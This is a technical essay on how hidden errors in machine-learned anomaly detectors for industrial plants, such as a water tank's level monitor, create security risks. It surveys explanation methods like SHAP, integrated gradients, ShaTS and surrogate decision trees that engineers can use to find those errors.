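Suppose two waterworks with identical tanks buy the same detector, which the vendor trained on one set of records. While the records were being made, a technician cleaned the level sensor every night between two and three and worked the valve by hand. The level reading did not change during that hour, so the detector learned that a constant reading is normal at that time of night. The test data came from the same weeks and contained no attack or fault during that hour, so the detector passed. Both waterworks now clean the sensor during the day.

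If a level sensor freezes by itself about once in ten years, at a random time of day, one freeze in 24 will fall within the blind hour. Each waterworks can then expect an unnoticed freeze about once in 240 years. If the valve is open at the time, the tank will overflow.

At one waterworks, nobody knows about the blind hour or wants to harm the plant. Even if its engineers found the error, they could reasonably give it the lowest priority. At the other waterworks, a former employee of the vendor knows about the blind hour and still has access to the plant's network. An intruder who falsified the level reading at a random time would have a one in 24 chance of hitting the blind hour, but the former employee will hit it every time by choosing when to act. The figure of 240 years is irrelevant here because it assumed that faults occur at random times.

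The two waterworks have identical detectors with identical test scores, but only the second has an adversary who knows about the blind hour. Its managers may have no way to learn about the adversary, but they can learn about the blind hour. An engineer who knew of it could add a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the level reading stays constant for a minute while the valve is open and demand is normal. The adversary's knowledge would then lose most of its value.

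The example also shows that the fourth premise is a little too strong. A float switch that cuts off the supply when the water reaches 900 millimetres would prevent the overflow even if nobody knew about the blind hour. Defenders can guard against unknown errors with general safeguards like this one, but they cannot repair an error or design a safeguard specifically for it until they know about it.

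### Evidence for the premises

Plants use learned models for protection and control, though it is hard to say how many. CISA and ASD's ACSC sort established and potential uses by the Purdue Model, which divides a plant's equipment into levels, from sensors and actuators at the bottom to business networks at the top. They report that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state. One level up, models look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert the operators. They give no figures for how common these uses are. *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that the adoption of AI in manufacturing remained limited. A hidden error is therefore a security concern for the plants that have such models, and how serious it is depends on what the model does. An error that silences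 an alarm is much more useful to an attacker than an error in a maintenance forecast that a technician checks before acting on it.

Müller-Quade describes a general way in which errors help attackers. Learned models have blind spots where a small manipulation is enough to cause a wrong prediction, and people can hardly tell why. The white paper's example is a stop sign that a vehicle's model no longer recognised after researchers put stickers on it. Defences against such manipulation exist, but Berghoff and colleagues conclude that attackers who adapt may get round any single published defence.

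Neither CISA and ASD's ACSC, nor Müller-Quade, nor Ben Zid and colleagues name a plant where a hidden model error caused a loss or where an attacker exploited such an error. The agencies' worked example, a model that predicts when a generator will fail, is fictional. Müller-Quade's examples come mostly from vehicles and medicine.

The closest example to an industrial case is an experiment on a simulated water treatment and distribution system. In *Cybersecurity Testing for Industry 4.0*, Ndiaye, Kirdan and Waedt (2024) gradually poisoned selected inputs of the system's fault detector and showed that this affected the detector's robustness and performance. A simulation can show that such an attack is possible, but not whether anyone has tried it on a working plant or how often it would succeed there.

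For now, the argument rests on experiments and reasoning instead of recorded losses. The lack of cases weakens it but does not refute it, because operators have good reasons to keep incidents private, and investigators can report a model error as the cause only if they can recognise one.

### False alarms and wrong diagnoses

A hidden error can also do damage by causing a detector to raise too many false alarms. At eight or nine false alarms a day, the tank's detector raises about 3,150 a year. If one real manipulation also occurs each year, roughly one alarm in 3,150 is genuine. Operators who stopped the supply for ten minutes to check each alarm would lose almost an hour and a half of operation a day.

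A hidden error can cause unplanned false alarms. Suppose the detector has learned to expect the full inflow whenever the valve is open. If a drop in supply pressure then cuts the inflow to 1.5 litres a second, the score rises by (0.5 / 0.05)² = 100 points, and every reading taken with the valve open sets off an alarm. The pressure could drop because the whole district waters its gardens on a hot day, or because someone with access to the pumping station lowers it deliberately. Operators would then either shut down a healthy plant or learn to ignore the detector.

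CISA and ASD's ACSC list unnecessary downtime among the risks of AI in OT. They add that erroneous alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, and they advise operators to compare the expected false alarms with the base rate of real ones. Availability matters more in a plant than in most offices because customers notice within minutes if, for example, their water supply stops.

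A hidden error can mislead investigators after an incident. If an intruder makes the tank overflow at half past two in the morning and the detector raises no alarm, the investigators may take the missing alarm as evidence that the readings were normal, blame the valve and replace it. The intruder would still have access to the network, and the detector would still miss attacks at that hour. A detector can also mistake a worn sensor for an attack, and the plant may then spend days searching its network for an intruder who was never there.

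According to the agencies' guidance, when people cannot understand how a model reached its decision, they have difficulty diagnosing and correcting errors, and recovery takes longer. The guidance recommends that plants log their models' inputs and outputs with the time of each. Such a log would show that the detector received a motionless level at half past two and gave it a low score, but not that the time of night was the reason. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), from the occupational-safety commission KAN, notes that the designers of complex learned systems often cannot explain satisfactorily, even afterwards, why a system behaved as it did.

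### Objections

Much of this work is ordinary quality assurance, as critics can point out. Calling a defect a security problem does not make it easier to find. The search uses the same methods, and a plant with very good quality assurance may already find most of what a security team would look for. The main difference is in priorities. Quality assurance engineers rank defects by how often they will occur and how much harm they will do, which puts the blind hour near the bottom. A security team also considers how someone could exploit the defect deliberately.

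That question affects both how engineers test a model and what vendors should tell their customers. Müller-Quade calls for techniques that generate unusual inputs automatically, so that engineers examine special cases as well as normal ones. CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI vendors to disclose not only vulnerabilities, as usual, but also any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A vendor who treats the blind hour as a quality defect might fix it in next year's version without telling customers.

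Most intruders will know less about a detector than its vendor does, and many will know nothing about it. But employees and contractors can know a great deal, and Müller-Quade points out that attackers can reconstruct a model from its responses to suitable inputs. Preparing training data also creates an opening, because gathering a plant's data in one place gives an intruder the means to plan a more targeted attack, as the agencies warn in their guidance.

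Whether an attacker can use the same error at several plants depends on the type of error. If a vendor sells one detector to fifty waterworks, all fifty share any mistake in its architecture or default settings, and someone who discovers the mistake at one plant can use it at the others. Errors that come from randomness in training may differ between plants if each plant trains its own copy, much as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks differed on pixelated photographs. An attacker's ignorance of those errors does protect the plant, but operators cannot manage this protection because they cannot keep a blind spot secret if they do not know it exists.

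Independent safety systems limit the damage, which is probably the most practical objection. Müller-Quade asks for a technical fallback in every AI system, and a float switch at 900 millimetres is one. But if the level reading froze at 600 millimetres with the valve closed, the tank would run dry in ten minutes and the switch would not help. Safety systems mostly protect people and equipment, while an attacker may be content to stop production or spoil the product.

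The same intruder can also compromise safety systems. KAN's *Demonstration of safety on digitally networked machines and installations in transformable factories* warns that inadequate security on networked machines can cause safety functions to fail and endanger workers. A German technical rule of 2022 sets cybersecurity requirements for safety-relevant measurement and control equipment, according to SmartFactory KL's *Trustworthiness* (2024), a white paper from a research initiative for networked production. A float switch with no network connection avoids the problem. If such a safeguard covers the harm in question, a hidden error in the detector matters much less.

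The last objection is that an explanation that helps a defender find an error may help an attacker find it too. There is considerable evidence for this objection. The *SoK* by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compares 25 studies in which researchers used explanations to copy a model, to find out whether a certain record was in its training data or to reconstruct private inputs. Explanations made copying easier. In their *SoK*, Nadeem and colleagues describe one such study, where attackers recovered training images more successfully with maps of the important image regions than with the model's predicted probabilities alone. They add that adversaries can also use explanations to make a model produce outputs they choose, so the harm extends beyond privacy.

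The strength of this objection depends on how an explanation reaches the attacker. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five paths: the target system releases it, the attacker derives it independently, it leaks through secondary disclosure, the attacker has privileged access, or someone has released an artefact that describes the model as a whole. A waterworks can narrow most of these by showing explanations only to staff who already have access to the detector and its logs. It cannot stop attackers from deriving explanations themselves, but hiding explanations from its own engineers would not stop them either. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep explanations of a plant's detector unpublished, but it does not justify going without them. BSI seems to take a similar view of transparency in general. According to a summary by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, BSI argues in its 2024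 white paper that transparency duties must be weighed against the risks of abuse and new forms of attack.

Attackers may also falsify an explanation. A further *SoK* (2022), on security analytics, cites studies in which researchers manipulated explanations to deceive users about a model's performance, and *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, examines the security weaknesses of explanation methods. An operator who believes a false explanation may leave the valve open when an unexplained alarm would have sent someone to look at the tank. A plant that uses explanations for its defence therefore has to protect the software that produces them as carefully as it protects the detector.

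## Finding which inputs mattered for one output

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input a score for its influence on one output of a model. For an alarm at the water tank, it might give the level reading a high score and the valve position a low one. The scores show which inputs moved the model's output, but not necessarily which reading is abnormal or which physical component caused the event. All three can differ for a single fault.

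Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks halfway but reports that it is open. Only 1 litre a second flows in instead of 2, customers draw 1 litre a second, and the level stays at 600 millimetres when the detector predicted 610. Suppose also that a wrong unit in the detector's settings makes it divide the inflow's prediction error by 3 instead of 0.05. The level then adds (10 / 2)² = 25 points to the alarm score, and the inflow adds (1 / 3)² ≈ 0.1. The level contributes far more to the score, even though the inflow reading is more abnormal, with an error 20 times its usual size compared with five times for the level. The faulty component is the valve, whose reported position is normal.

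Attribution methods show only which inputs moved the output. A correct attribution would point to the level here, which is of little use to a technician looking for the broken part. It would be more useful to an engineer checking the detector, because an inflow that drops by half but adds almost nothing to the score suggests a wrong setting. Comparing each reading with its usual range is enough to find the abnormal one, without any attribution. Finding the broken component takes knowledge of the plant. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) have the algorithm supply symptoms, which an expert combines with knowledge of the system to work out the cause.

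### Slopes: the gradient and LIME

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a model f, the score of input i is ∂f/∂xᵢ. A neural network's gradient takes little computation, but it requires access to the network's internals. The method also requires an output that changes smoothly, and a random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

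A gradient measures how a further small change in an input would affect the output, not how the output reached its present value. For example, an alarm value might rise by 0.1 for each millimetre of level error and stop at 1. At an error of 20 millimetres, one more millimetre would not change the alarm value, so the gradient is zero even though the level error alone caused the alarm.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016, estimates slopes without looking inside the model. It generates perhaps a thousand variations of the actual input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear surrogate model to the results. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, describe the fit as a search for the coefficients β that minimise

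(1/N) Σₙ ( f(xⁿ) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢⁿ )² + ν Σᵢ |βᵢ|

where xⁿ is the nth of the N variations. The first part measures how badly the linear model fits. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes many of them to zero, so that the explanation mentions only a few inputs, and ν sets the strength of this penalty. Each βᵢ is the attribution of input i.

LIME assumes that the model is close to linear in the neighbourhood from which it draws the variations, and someone has to choose the size of that neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is very small and the penalty is negligible, the coefficients approach the gradient, so LIME also returns zero for the saturated alarm. A linear model may fit a large neighbourhood so badly that its coefficients mean little.

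### Increments: integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients avoid the saturation problem by following the output all the way from a reference input, the baseline x′, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along this line, which software approximates by averaging the gradient at several points. For the saturated alarm, with a baseline of no error, the gradient is 0.1 over the first 10 millimetres and zero over the next 10. The average is 0.05, and 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the level error's score equals the full alarm output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

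Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, name two requirements that the method meets. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Second, two networks that always produce the same outputs from the same inputs must receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Like the plain gradient, the method works only for models whose gradient exists and is available.

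The scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose a model computes f = L × V, so its output is 6 at L = 2 and V = 3. With a baseline of (0, 0), L rises from 0 to 2 and V from 0 to 3. The gradient for L equals V, which averages 1.5 along the path, so L's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for V equals L, which averages 1, so V's score is 3 × 1 = 3. With a baseline of (0, 3), V stays at 3, so its score is 0. The gradient for L is 3 throughout, so L's score is 2 × 3 = 6.

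| Method | Score of L | Score of V |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 3) | 6 | 0 |
| Average over the two baselines | 4.5 | 1.5 |

All of these scores are correct. The question "why is the output 6?" has no definite answer until we specify what to compare it with. The baseline (0, 0) sets both inputs to zero. The baseline (0, 3) keeps V at its present value, so V cannot account for any difference in the output. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline, and two engineers who used different baselines could disagree over scores that are both correct.

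Zero is rarely a neutral baseline in a plant. A tank level of zero, for example, means the tank is empty. Averages are not much better, because an on/off valve is never in its average position. Many plants also have several normal modes, such as idling and running at full load, and an average across them may not match any of them.

Sipple and Youssef therefore use real normal records as baselines. They take the training records that the detector rates as most clearly normal, group them into clusters and draw some from each cluster, so that rare operating modes are included. For each anomaly, they use the nearest of these records as the baseline, so they compare an alarm at full load with normal running at full load. They prove that two almost identical baselines give almost identical attributions if they have the same detector score and are the same distance from the anomaly.

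The choice between modes can still be arbitrary. In one of their illustrations, an anomaly lies equally far from two modes. The whole score goes to the first input if the anomaly is compared with one mode, and to the second input if it is compared with the other. Which mode is nearest also depends on how engineers scale the sensors relative to one another, so a scaling mistake like the one in the tank's detector could lead to the wrong baseline.

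Averaging the attributions over many normal records, as in the last row of the table, avoids having to choose a single baseline. But the records must represent normal operation well, and the result combines several different comparisons.

### Shares: the Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payment among players who earned it together. In an attribution, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payment. For any group S of inputs, v(S) is the output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others take typical values. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

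Suppose the tank's alarm score is 10 points above its normal average, and the inputs are the level L, the inflow F and the valve position V. Replacing different inputs gives these values:

- v(none) = 0, v(L) = 4, v(F) = 1, v(V) = 0
- v(LF) = 6, v(LV) = 7, v(FV) = 1, v(LFV) = 10

If L comes first, it adds 4 points. If F comes next, it adds 2, raising the score to 6, and V adds the remaining 4. The other orders work the same way.

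| Order | L adds | F adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, F, V | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| L, V, F | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| F, L, V | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| F, V, L | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| V, L, F | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| V, F, L | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 6.33 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The shares sum to 10, apart from rounding. For n inputs, the same average is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

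The inflow and the valve position receive the same share for different reasons, which a list of shares does not show. The inflow adds at least 1 point in every order. The valve position adds nothing unless the level has already been added, and then it adds 3 or 4 points, because a constant level combined with an open valve makes the reading suspicious.

The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal shares. An input that adds the same amount to every group gets that amount. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

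SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, is a family of methods and a software package for estimating these shares. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) compares eleven earlier systems that explain industrial models, eight of which use SHAP. Estimates are necessary because three inputs form only eight groups, but SWaT's 51 signals form more than two million billion, too many to test them all. The TreeSHAP version uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact shares quickly. KernelSHAP works with any model by testing a sample of the groups and fitting a surrogate model to the results.

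Shapley values also depend on a baseline, which is the set of "typical values" that replace missing inputs. For f = L × V, replacing missing inputs with zeros gives shares of 3 and 3, and replacing them with the values (0, 3) gives 6 and 0. Integrated gradients gives the same shares in both cases. Idé and Abe prove more generally that Shapley values and integrated gradients averaged over many baselines agree as long as the model is well described by terms that multiply at most two inputs together.

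Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree on a complicated model, as Gravanis and colleagues found with a neural network that recognises faults in the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process. For a fault in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, both methods gave their highest scores to the reactor's temperature and the flow and outlet temperature of its cooling water, but in different orders. For a fault in the composition of a feed stream, integrated gradients again pointed to the reactor's cooling water, while SHAP pointed to the compressor's power and the temperature of the separator's cooling water. The network recognised both faults with 99% accuracy.

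Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative for the feed fault because the two variables it highlighted had moved further from normal operation. This is a good reason to think those variables were abnormal, but it does not show that the network relied on them, which an attribution is supposed to establish. None of the four highlighted variables measures composition, so neither method led directly to the cause.

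Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, examined whether Shapley values are good at finding an abnormal sensor. They compared a sensor's Shapley value with v(i), the output of a classifier that receives only that sensor's reading. Their mathematically ideal classifiers output the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the readings under an anomaly divided by their probability in normal operation. If the sensors are statistically independent, the output for a group is the sum of the outputs for its members. A sensor then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value equals v(i), but the computation needed for the full Shapley calculation grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

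The two tests differ when sensors are correlated, as real sensors are. With two strongly correlated sensors and a constant offset on one of them, the Shapley test made fewer errors than the other test when the correlation was positive and more when it was negative. Two ideal sensors are much simpler than a waterworks, but the result shows that the more elaborate calculation does not always locate a bad sensor better.

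### Why plant data are difficult

When a detector relies on prediction errors, an attribution can easily explain the prediction instead of the alarm. The tank's detector predicts a level of 610 millimetres from the last minute of readings, and attributing this prediction shows which readings led to 610. The scores are the same whether the sensor then reports 610, which is normal, or 600, which raises the alarm. Idé and Abe prove that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all have this weakness, even when engineers apply them to the difference between the predicted and observed readings. The observed reading is a fixed number, so subtracting it does not change how the result responds to the inputs.

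Explaining the squared alarm score helps only in part. If the detector predicts a single reading y with the usual error s, the slope of its score is

∂/∂xᵢ ( (f(x) − y) / s )² = 2 (f(x) − y) / s² × ∂f/∂xᵢ

When a detector predicts only one reading, the deviation multiplies every input's slope by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change. A detector that predicts many readings does better because each reading's error weights its own slopes, which moves the inputs behind the largest errors up the ranking. The observed reading also has to count as an input to the score. Otherwise, when a level sensor has just frozen, none of the resulting alarm can be attributed to that sensor.

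When a detector predicts many readings, engineers must also decide whether to explain the total score or one of its parts. Listing the parts takes no extra work, as with the level's 25 points out of 26, but the cause of the largest error may be in another reading. An example is the detector that predicts a change in level of 10q − 10 millimetres, where q is the inflow in litres a second. If an intruder reports an inflow of 3 litres a second when the true inflow is 2, the detector predicts a rise of 20 millimetres, but the level rises by only 10. The error appears in the level, and tracing the level's prediction back to its inputs leads to the false inflow reading.

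Correlation between sensors can make LIME and SHAP attributions unreliable. Both methods test the model on altered inputs, and in a plant many alterations are physically impossible. Suppose there is inflow only when a valve is open, and the valve is open in half of the normal records. If SHAP leaves the valve open and takes the inflow from a random normal record, half of the test inputs will combine an open valve with no inflow. That combination was not in the detector's training data, so the detector's output may be arbitrary, and the attribution depends on that output.

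One remedy is to choose substitutes that fit the remaining readings, but this changes what Shapley values mean. Consider a model that outputs 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed, and never uses the inflow. In the records, the valve is open half the time, and the inflow is always 2 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed. Suppose the valve is now open. With random substitutes, keeping only the inflow reading gives an average output of 0.5, the same as keeping neither reading, so the inflow's share is 0 and the valve's is 0.5. With fitting substitutes, an inflow of 2 implies an open valve, so keeping either reading gives an output of 1. Each reading therefore receives a share of 0.25, although the model ignores the inflow.

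Substitutes that fit the other inputs mislead an engineer who is looking for hidden errors. If a detector depends only on the valve position and fails when the supply pressure drops, these substitutes would make it look as if it also used the inflow. Random substitutes show what the model uses, but they test it on impossible states. An operator who wants to know what is unusual about the plant may reasonably prefer substitutes that fit.

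Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, use fitting substitutes without Shapley values. They replace one sensor's readings at a time with those from the K normal windows that resemble the present one most closely in all the other sensors. The score of sensor j is the average fall in the anomaly score f:

φⱼ = (1/K) Σ [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j's readings replaced) ]

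The method searches for windows of sensor readings similar to the one that raised the alarm. Comparing windows directly is unreliable with dozens of sensors, so the method first compresses each window to a few numbers and compares those. Mishra and colleagues report that the method identified the manipulated sensors in SWaT more accurately than existing methods.

Under this formula, an input that the model ignores always scores zero. The valve in the last example also scores zero, even though the output depends entirely on it, because the valve is open in every normal record with an inflow of 2 and the replacement changes nothing. A sensor scores highly only if its readings differ from what the other sensors imply and the detector responds to the difference. The score therefore comes close to showing which reading is abnormal, which suits an operator better than an auditor. It also relies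 on the other sensors being right, because an attacker who falsifies several readings so that they agree with each other changes which normal windows look similar.

### Grouping the inputs: ShaTS

Time windows multiply the number of inputs. Franco de la Peña and colleagues built a detector for SWaT that receives ten seconds of data at a time. It uses 44 sensors and actuators, but the software represents each on/off device with several binary values, so there are 69 values per second and 690 per window. Ordinary SHAP treats these as 690 separate inputs, and an engineer then adds up the scores for each sensor. Because SHAP alters the inputs separately, some of the altered windows contain a level sensor's real reading at one second and a reading from another day at the next, so the water level appears to jump.

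Their method, ShaTS (Shapley values for Time Series models), forms groups before it computes any shares, and each group keeps or loses its actual values as a whole. Engineers can choose between three kinds of grouping:

- By time, all readings from the same second form a group, which gives ten groups and shows when the suspicious readings occurred.
- By sensor or actuator, all ten seconds of one device form a group, which gives 44 groups.
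- By process, all devices in one stage of the treatment plant form a group, which gives six.

Calculating the exact share for one of 44 devices would still require evaluating almost nine trillion combinations of the other 43. ShaTS therefore estimates the share from a sample of at most 880 combinations, spread across different sizes.

The detector found 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each detected attack, Franco de la Peña and colleagues checked whether the device with the highest average share was one the attacker had manipulated. They report that ShaTS was right in 14 cases and KernelSHAP with later addition in 6, although their list of individual attacks supports only 13 and 5. ShaTS identified the correct stage of the plant in 19 cases and KernelSHAP in 8. In an attack on a chemical analyser, ShaTS gave that device 91.7% of the total, while KernelSHAP gave it 17.8% and ranked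 it second.

ShaTS can point to different places when it groups the same inputs by device and by plant stage. In one attack on an inlet valve, it gave the highest share, 31.4%, to the tank's level sensor. This may correctly explain what moved the detector's output, but the test counts it as an error because the valve was the component attacked. ShaTS still identified the right stage, which would have sent a technician to the right place. In an attack on a pump, it ranked the pump first among devices, with only 9.1%, but ranked the wrong stage first.

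Grouping by time showed that the detector had learned a slightly different rule from the one used to label the windows. Each window had the label of its last second, so a window that ended after an attack counted as normal. But after the first attack ended, the detector kept raising the alarm until no part of the attack remained in the window. When only one second of the attack was left, ShaTS correctly gave that second nearly all the weight.

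Speed matters because SWaT produces a new reading every second, and explanations that take longer than that fall behind the data. ShaTS's running time hardly changed as the window grew from 2 to 60 seconds, because it always computes 44 shares. With larger windows, KernelSHAP soon took more than a second per window and often exceeded the graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory.

There are reasons for caution about these results. The detector was trained on recorded attacks and tested on short slices of the same recording, so its training data often included other parts of the attacks it was tested on. As Kus and colleagues showed for the gas pipeline, a detector tested this way may have memorised the attacks. An explanation method that does well on such a detector may do worse on one that has learned only normal operation. ShaTS also took its substitute values from records in which 12.1% of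 the windows were attack windows, so its baseline was not purely normal. Grouping keeps each sensor's readings consistent over time, but ShaTS can still combine an open valve with an inflow of zero.

### Pairs of inputs

Another method of 2025 addresses what the Shapley shares hid at the tank, where the level and the valve position were suspicious only together. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, replace LIME's linear surrogate with a factorization machine, a model that recommendation systems use to predict which customers will like which products. It adds a term for every pair of inputs:

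ŷ = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σ_{i<j} ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Each input has its own weight wᵢ and a short list of numbers vᵢ. The weight of a pair of inputs is the dot product of their lists. These experiments used lists of ten numbers, so the surrogate needs far fewer parameters than it would with a separate weight for each of SWaT's 1,275 pairs. It could represent L × V exactly, which no linear surrogate can.

Avdalović and colleagues tested the method on a detector that had learned only normal operation. In attacks on several SWaT devices at once, it ranked a manipulated device first in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for SHAP. But the detector had found only eight such attacks, so the difference is weak evidence that the method is better. Over all SWaT attacks, the method was right 7% of the time and SHAP 6%, and SHAP ranked the manipulated devices higher on average. SHAP did much better in the ShaTS experiment,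 which used data from the same plant, with 5 correct answers out of 21. The two experiments used different detectors and scoring rules, so an explanation method's success rate means little unless the detector is named with it.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a detector checks only the level, predicts that it will change by 10q − 10 millimetres, where q is the inflow in litres a second, and raises an alarm above 14 points. The inflow is 2 litres a second, but the level stays at 600 millimetres instead of rising to 610, which gives 25 points. The alarm would not have sounded if the level had reached 603 millimetres, or if the inflow had been 1.74 litres a second. Operators may find this easier to use than a list of shares, because it is stated in millimetres and litres and suggests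 what to check.

Which change counts as smallest depends on the scale. The change in level is about one and a half times its sensor's usual error and the change in inflow is about five times, so the level change is smaller under this detector's settings. With level measured in millimetres and inflow in litres per second, the inflow change is the smaller number.

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, use a closely related idea to explain deviations from a prediction. Their method looks for the correction δ to the inputs that minimises

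(y − f(x + δ))² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σᵢ δᵢ² + ν Σᵢ |δᵢ|

The first term is small if the model's prediction from the corrected inputs is close to the observed reading y, relative to the model's usual uncertainty σ. The other two terms, weighted by λ and ν, keep the correction small and limit it to a few inputs. At the tank, the inflow would have to be close to 1 litre a second to account for a constant level. Unlike LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients applied to the prediction, this correction disappears when the observed reading matches the predicted one. Engineers can also rule out corrections that are physically impossible.

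For the tank, a corrected inflow of 1 litre a second fits a valve stuck halfway and an inflow sensor that reads too high. It cannot show that a customer has begun to draw more water, because attribution can only score what the plant measures.

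## Inspecting what a model has learned overall

An attribution covers one output, and engineers usually ask for one after an alarm. They would have no reason to ask about the detector with the blind hour, which accepts a frozen level reading between two and three in the morning, because its error is a failure to raise alarms. Other errors become visible only when engineers compare attributions. Suppose the pump model predicts a start at six on a Monday and an attribution gives most of the weight to the time of day. That looks reasonable in a plant whose shift begins at six. Engineers would need many attributions, including some from mornings with a full tank, to see that the water level never affects the prediction.

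A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, or at least across a large dataset, while a local explanation covers a single output. *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a white paper on certifying AI by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues, gives the example of a model that decides on loans. A global explanation might be that everyone who earns more than a certain amount gets a loan, and a local one that a particular applicant earned too little. Experts interviewed for the paper thought complete global explanations would be ideal for assurance, but unrealistic. Most existing methods give only local explanations. The *SoK* on security analytics classes 16 of the 17 explanation methods it lists as local.

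### Plotting the output against one input

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. The engineer takes N records, sets input j to the same value z in all of them, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the model's outputs:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/N) Σₙ f(xⁿ with input j set to z)

Repeating this for other values of z gives a curve. The curve can distinguish the two tank detectors that had equal test scores because the inflow and the valve position always agreed in the records. The detector that relies on the valve position does not use the inflow, so its curve is flat. The curve for the detector that relies on the inflow rises from −10 millimetres at no inflow to +10 millimetres at 2 litres a second.

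Averaging can also hide a dependence. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when the valve position contradicts the movement of the level and 0 when they agree, and the level rises in half the records and falls in the other half. The average output is 0.5 whether the valve is set to "open" or "closed" in every record, so the curve is flat even though the valve position matters in each one. Drawing a separate curve for each record reveals the dependence, because half of the curves go up and half go down.

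These plots also depend on which samples someone analyses, and *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) counts them among the methods that can mislead for that reason. To find the blind hour, an engineer would need a window in which the level is frozen while the valve is open. Changing the time of day in that window would give a high alarm score except between two and three, when the score would be low. If every window in the plot comes from normal operation, the score may stay low all day.

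Plots are good at revealing training errors, such as the pump model's reliance on the clock, and they also reveal some configuration errors. If the tank detector's settings have the wrong unit, the alarm score hardly responds to the inflow, so the curve is almost flat where it should be steep. The separate checks, an architecture error, would appear as parallel curves, because changing the valve position would have the same effect whether the level was rising or falling. However, covering every pair of signals takes many plots, and the method, like SHAP, also tests the model on physically impossible states.

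### Fitting a decision tree to the model

A surrogate decision tree puts the model's behaviour into rules such as "if the level is constant and the valve is open, raise the alarm". Jacobs and colleagues developed a tool called Trustee that extracts such a tree from any model, given the model and its training data. It works as follows:

1. The model labels the training data, so that the tree learns the model's answers and not the true ones.
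2. Trustee draws a random sample, fits a tree to one part of it and tests the tree on the rest.
3. It adds the cases in which the tree and the model disagree to the data, with the model's answers, so that later trees see more of them.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, it keeps the tree that agrees best with the model.
5. It prunes this tree to the k branches that cover the most cases.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the other finished trees.

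The last step guards against a tree whose rules come from one unusual sample. Pruning is necessary because an unrestricted tree can have thousands of nodes, more than anyone will read.

For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure the agreement between the tree and the model with the F1 score. Applied to alarms, this is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the tree's alarms that the model also raised, and the share of the model's alarms that the tree reproduced. The score is 1 if both raise exactly the same alarms and 0 if they share none.

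Trustee also produces a report with the tree, the inputs it uses and the number of cases on each branch. If a few inputs are enough to classify most of the data, the model has probably learned a shortcut, or the task is too simple to need machine learning. A person who knows the field has to decide which. Jacobs and colleagues state that a confirmed shortcut proves the model has a problem, but that the absence of suspicious rules in the tree does not prove the model is sound.

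Trustee has been used to demonstrate shortcuts, spurious correlations and failures on data unlike the training data in published models with public code and data. Its documentation includes a neural network that recognises VPN traffic and Pensieve, a model that selects the bit rate for data sent over a network. Kumar and Thing (2024) later used Trustee and SHAP to examine deep-learning intrusion detectors on two attack datasets. These applications all concern network traffic. A decision tree for a plant's sensors may be harder to read, because each rule would have to refer to readings at several moments.

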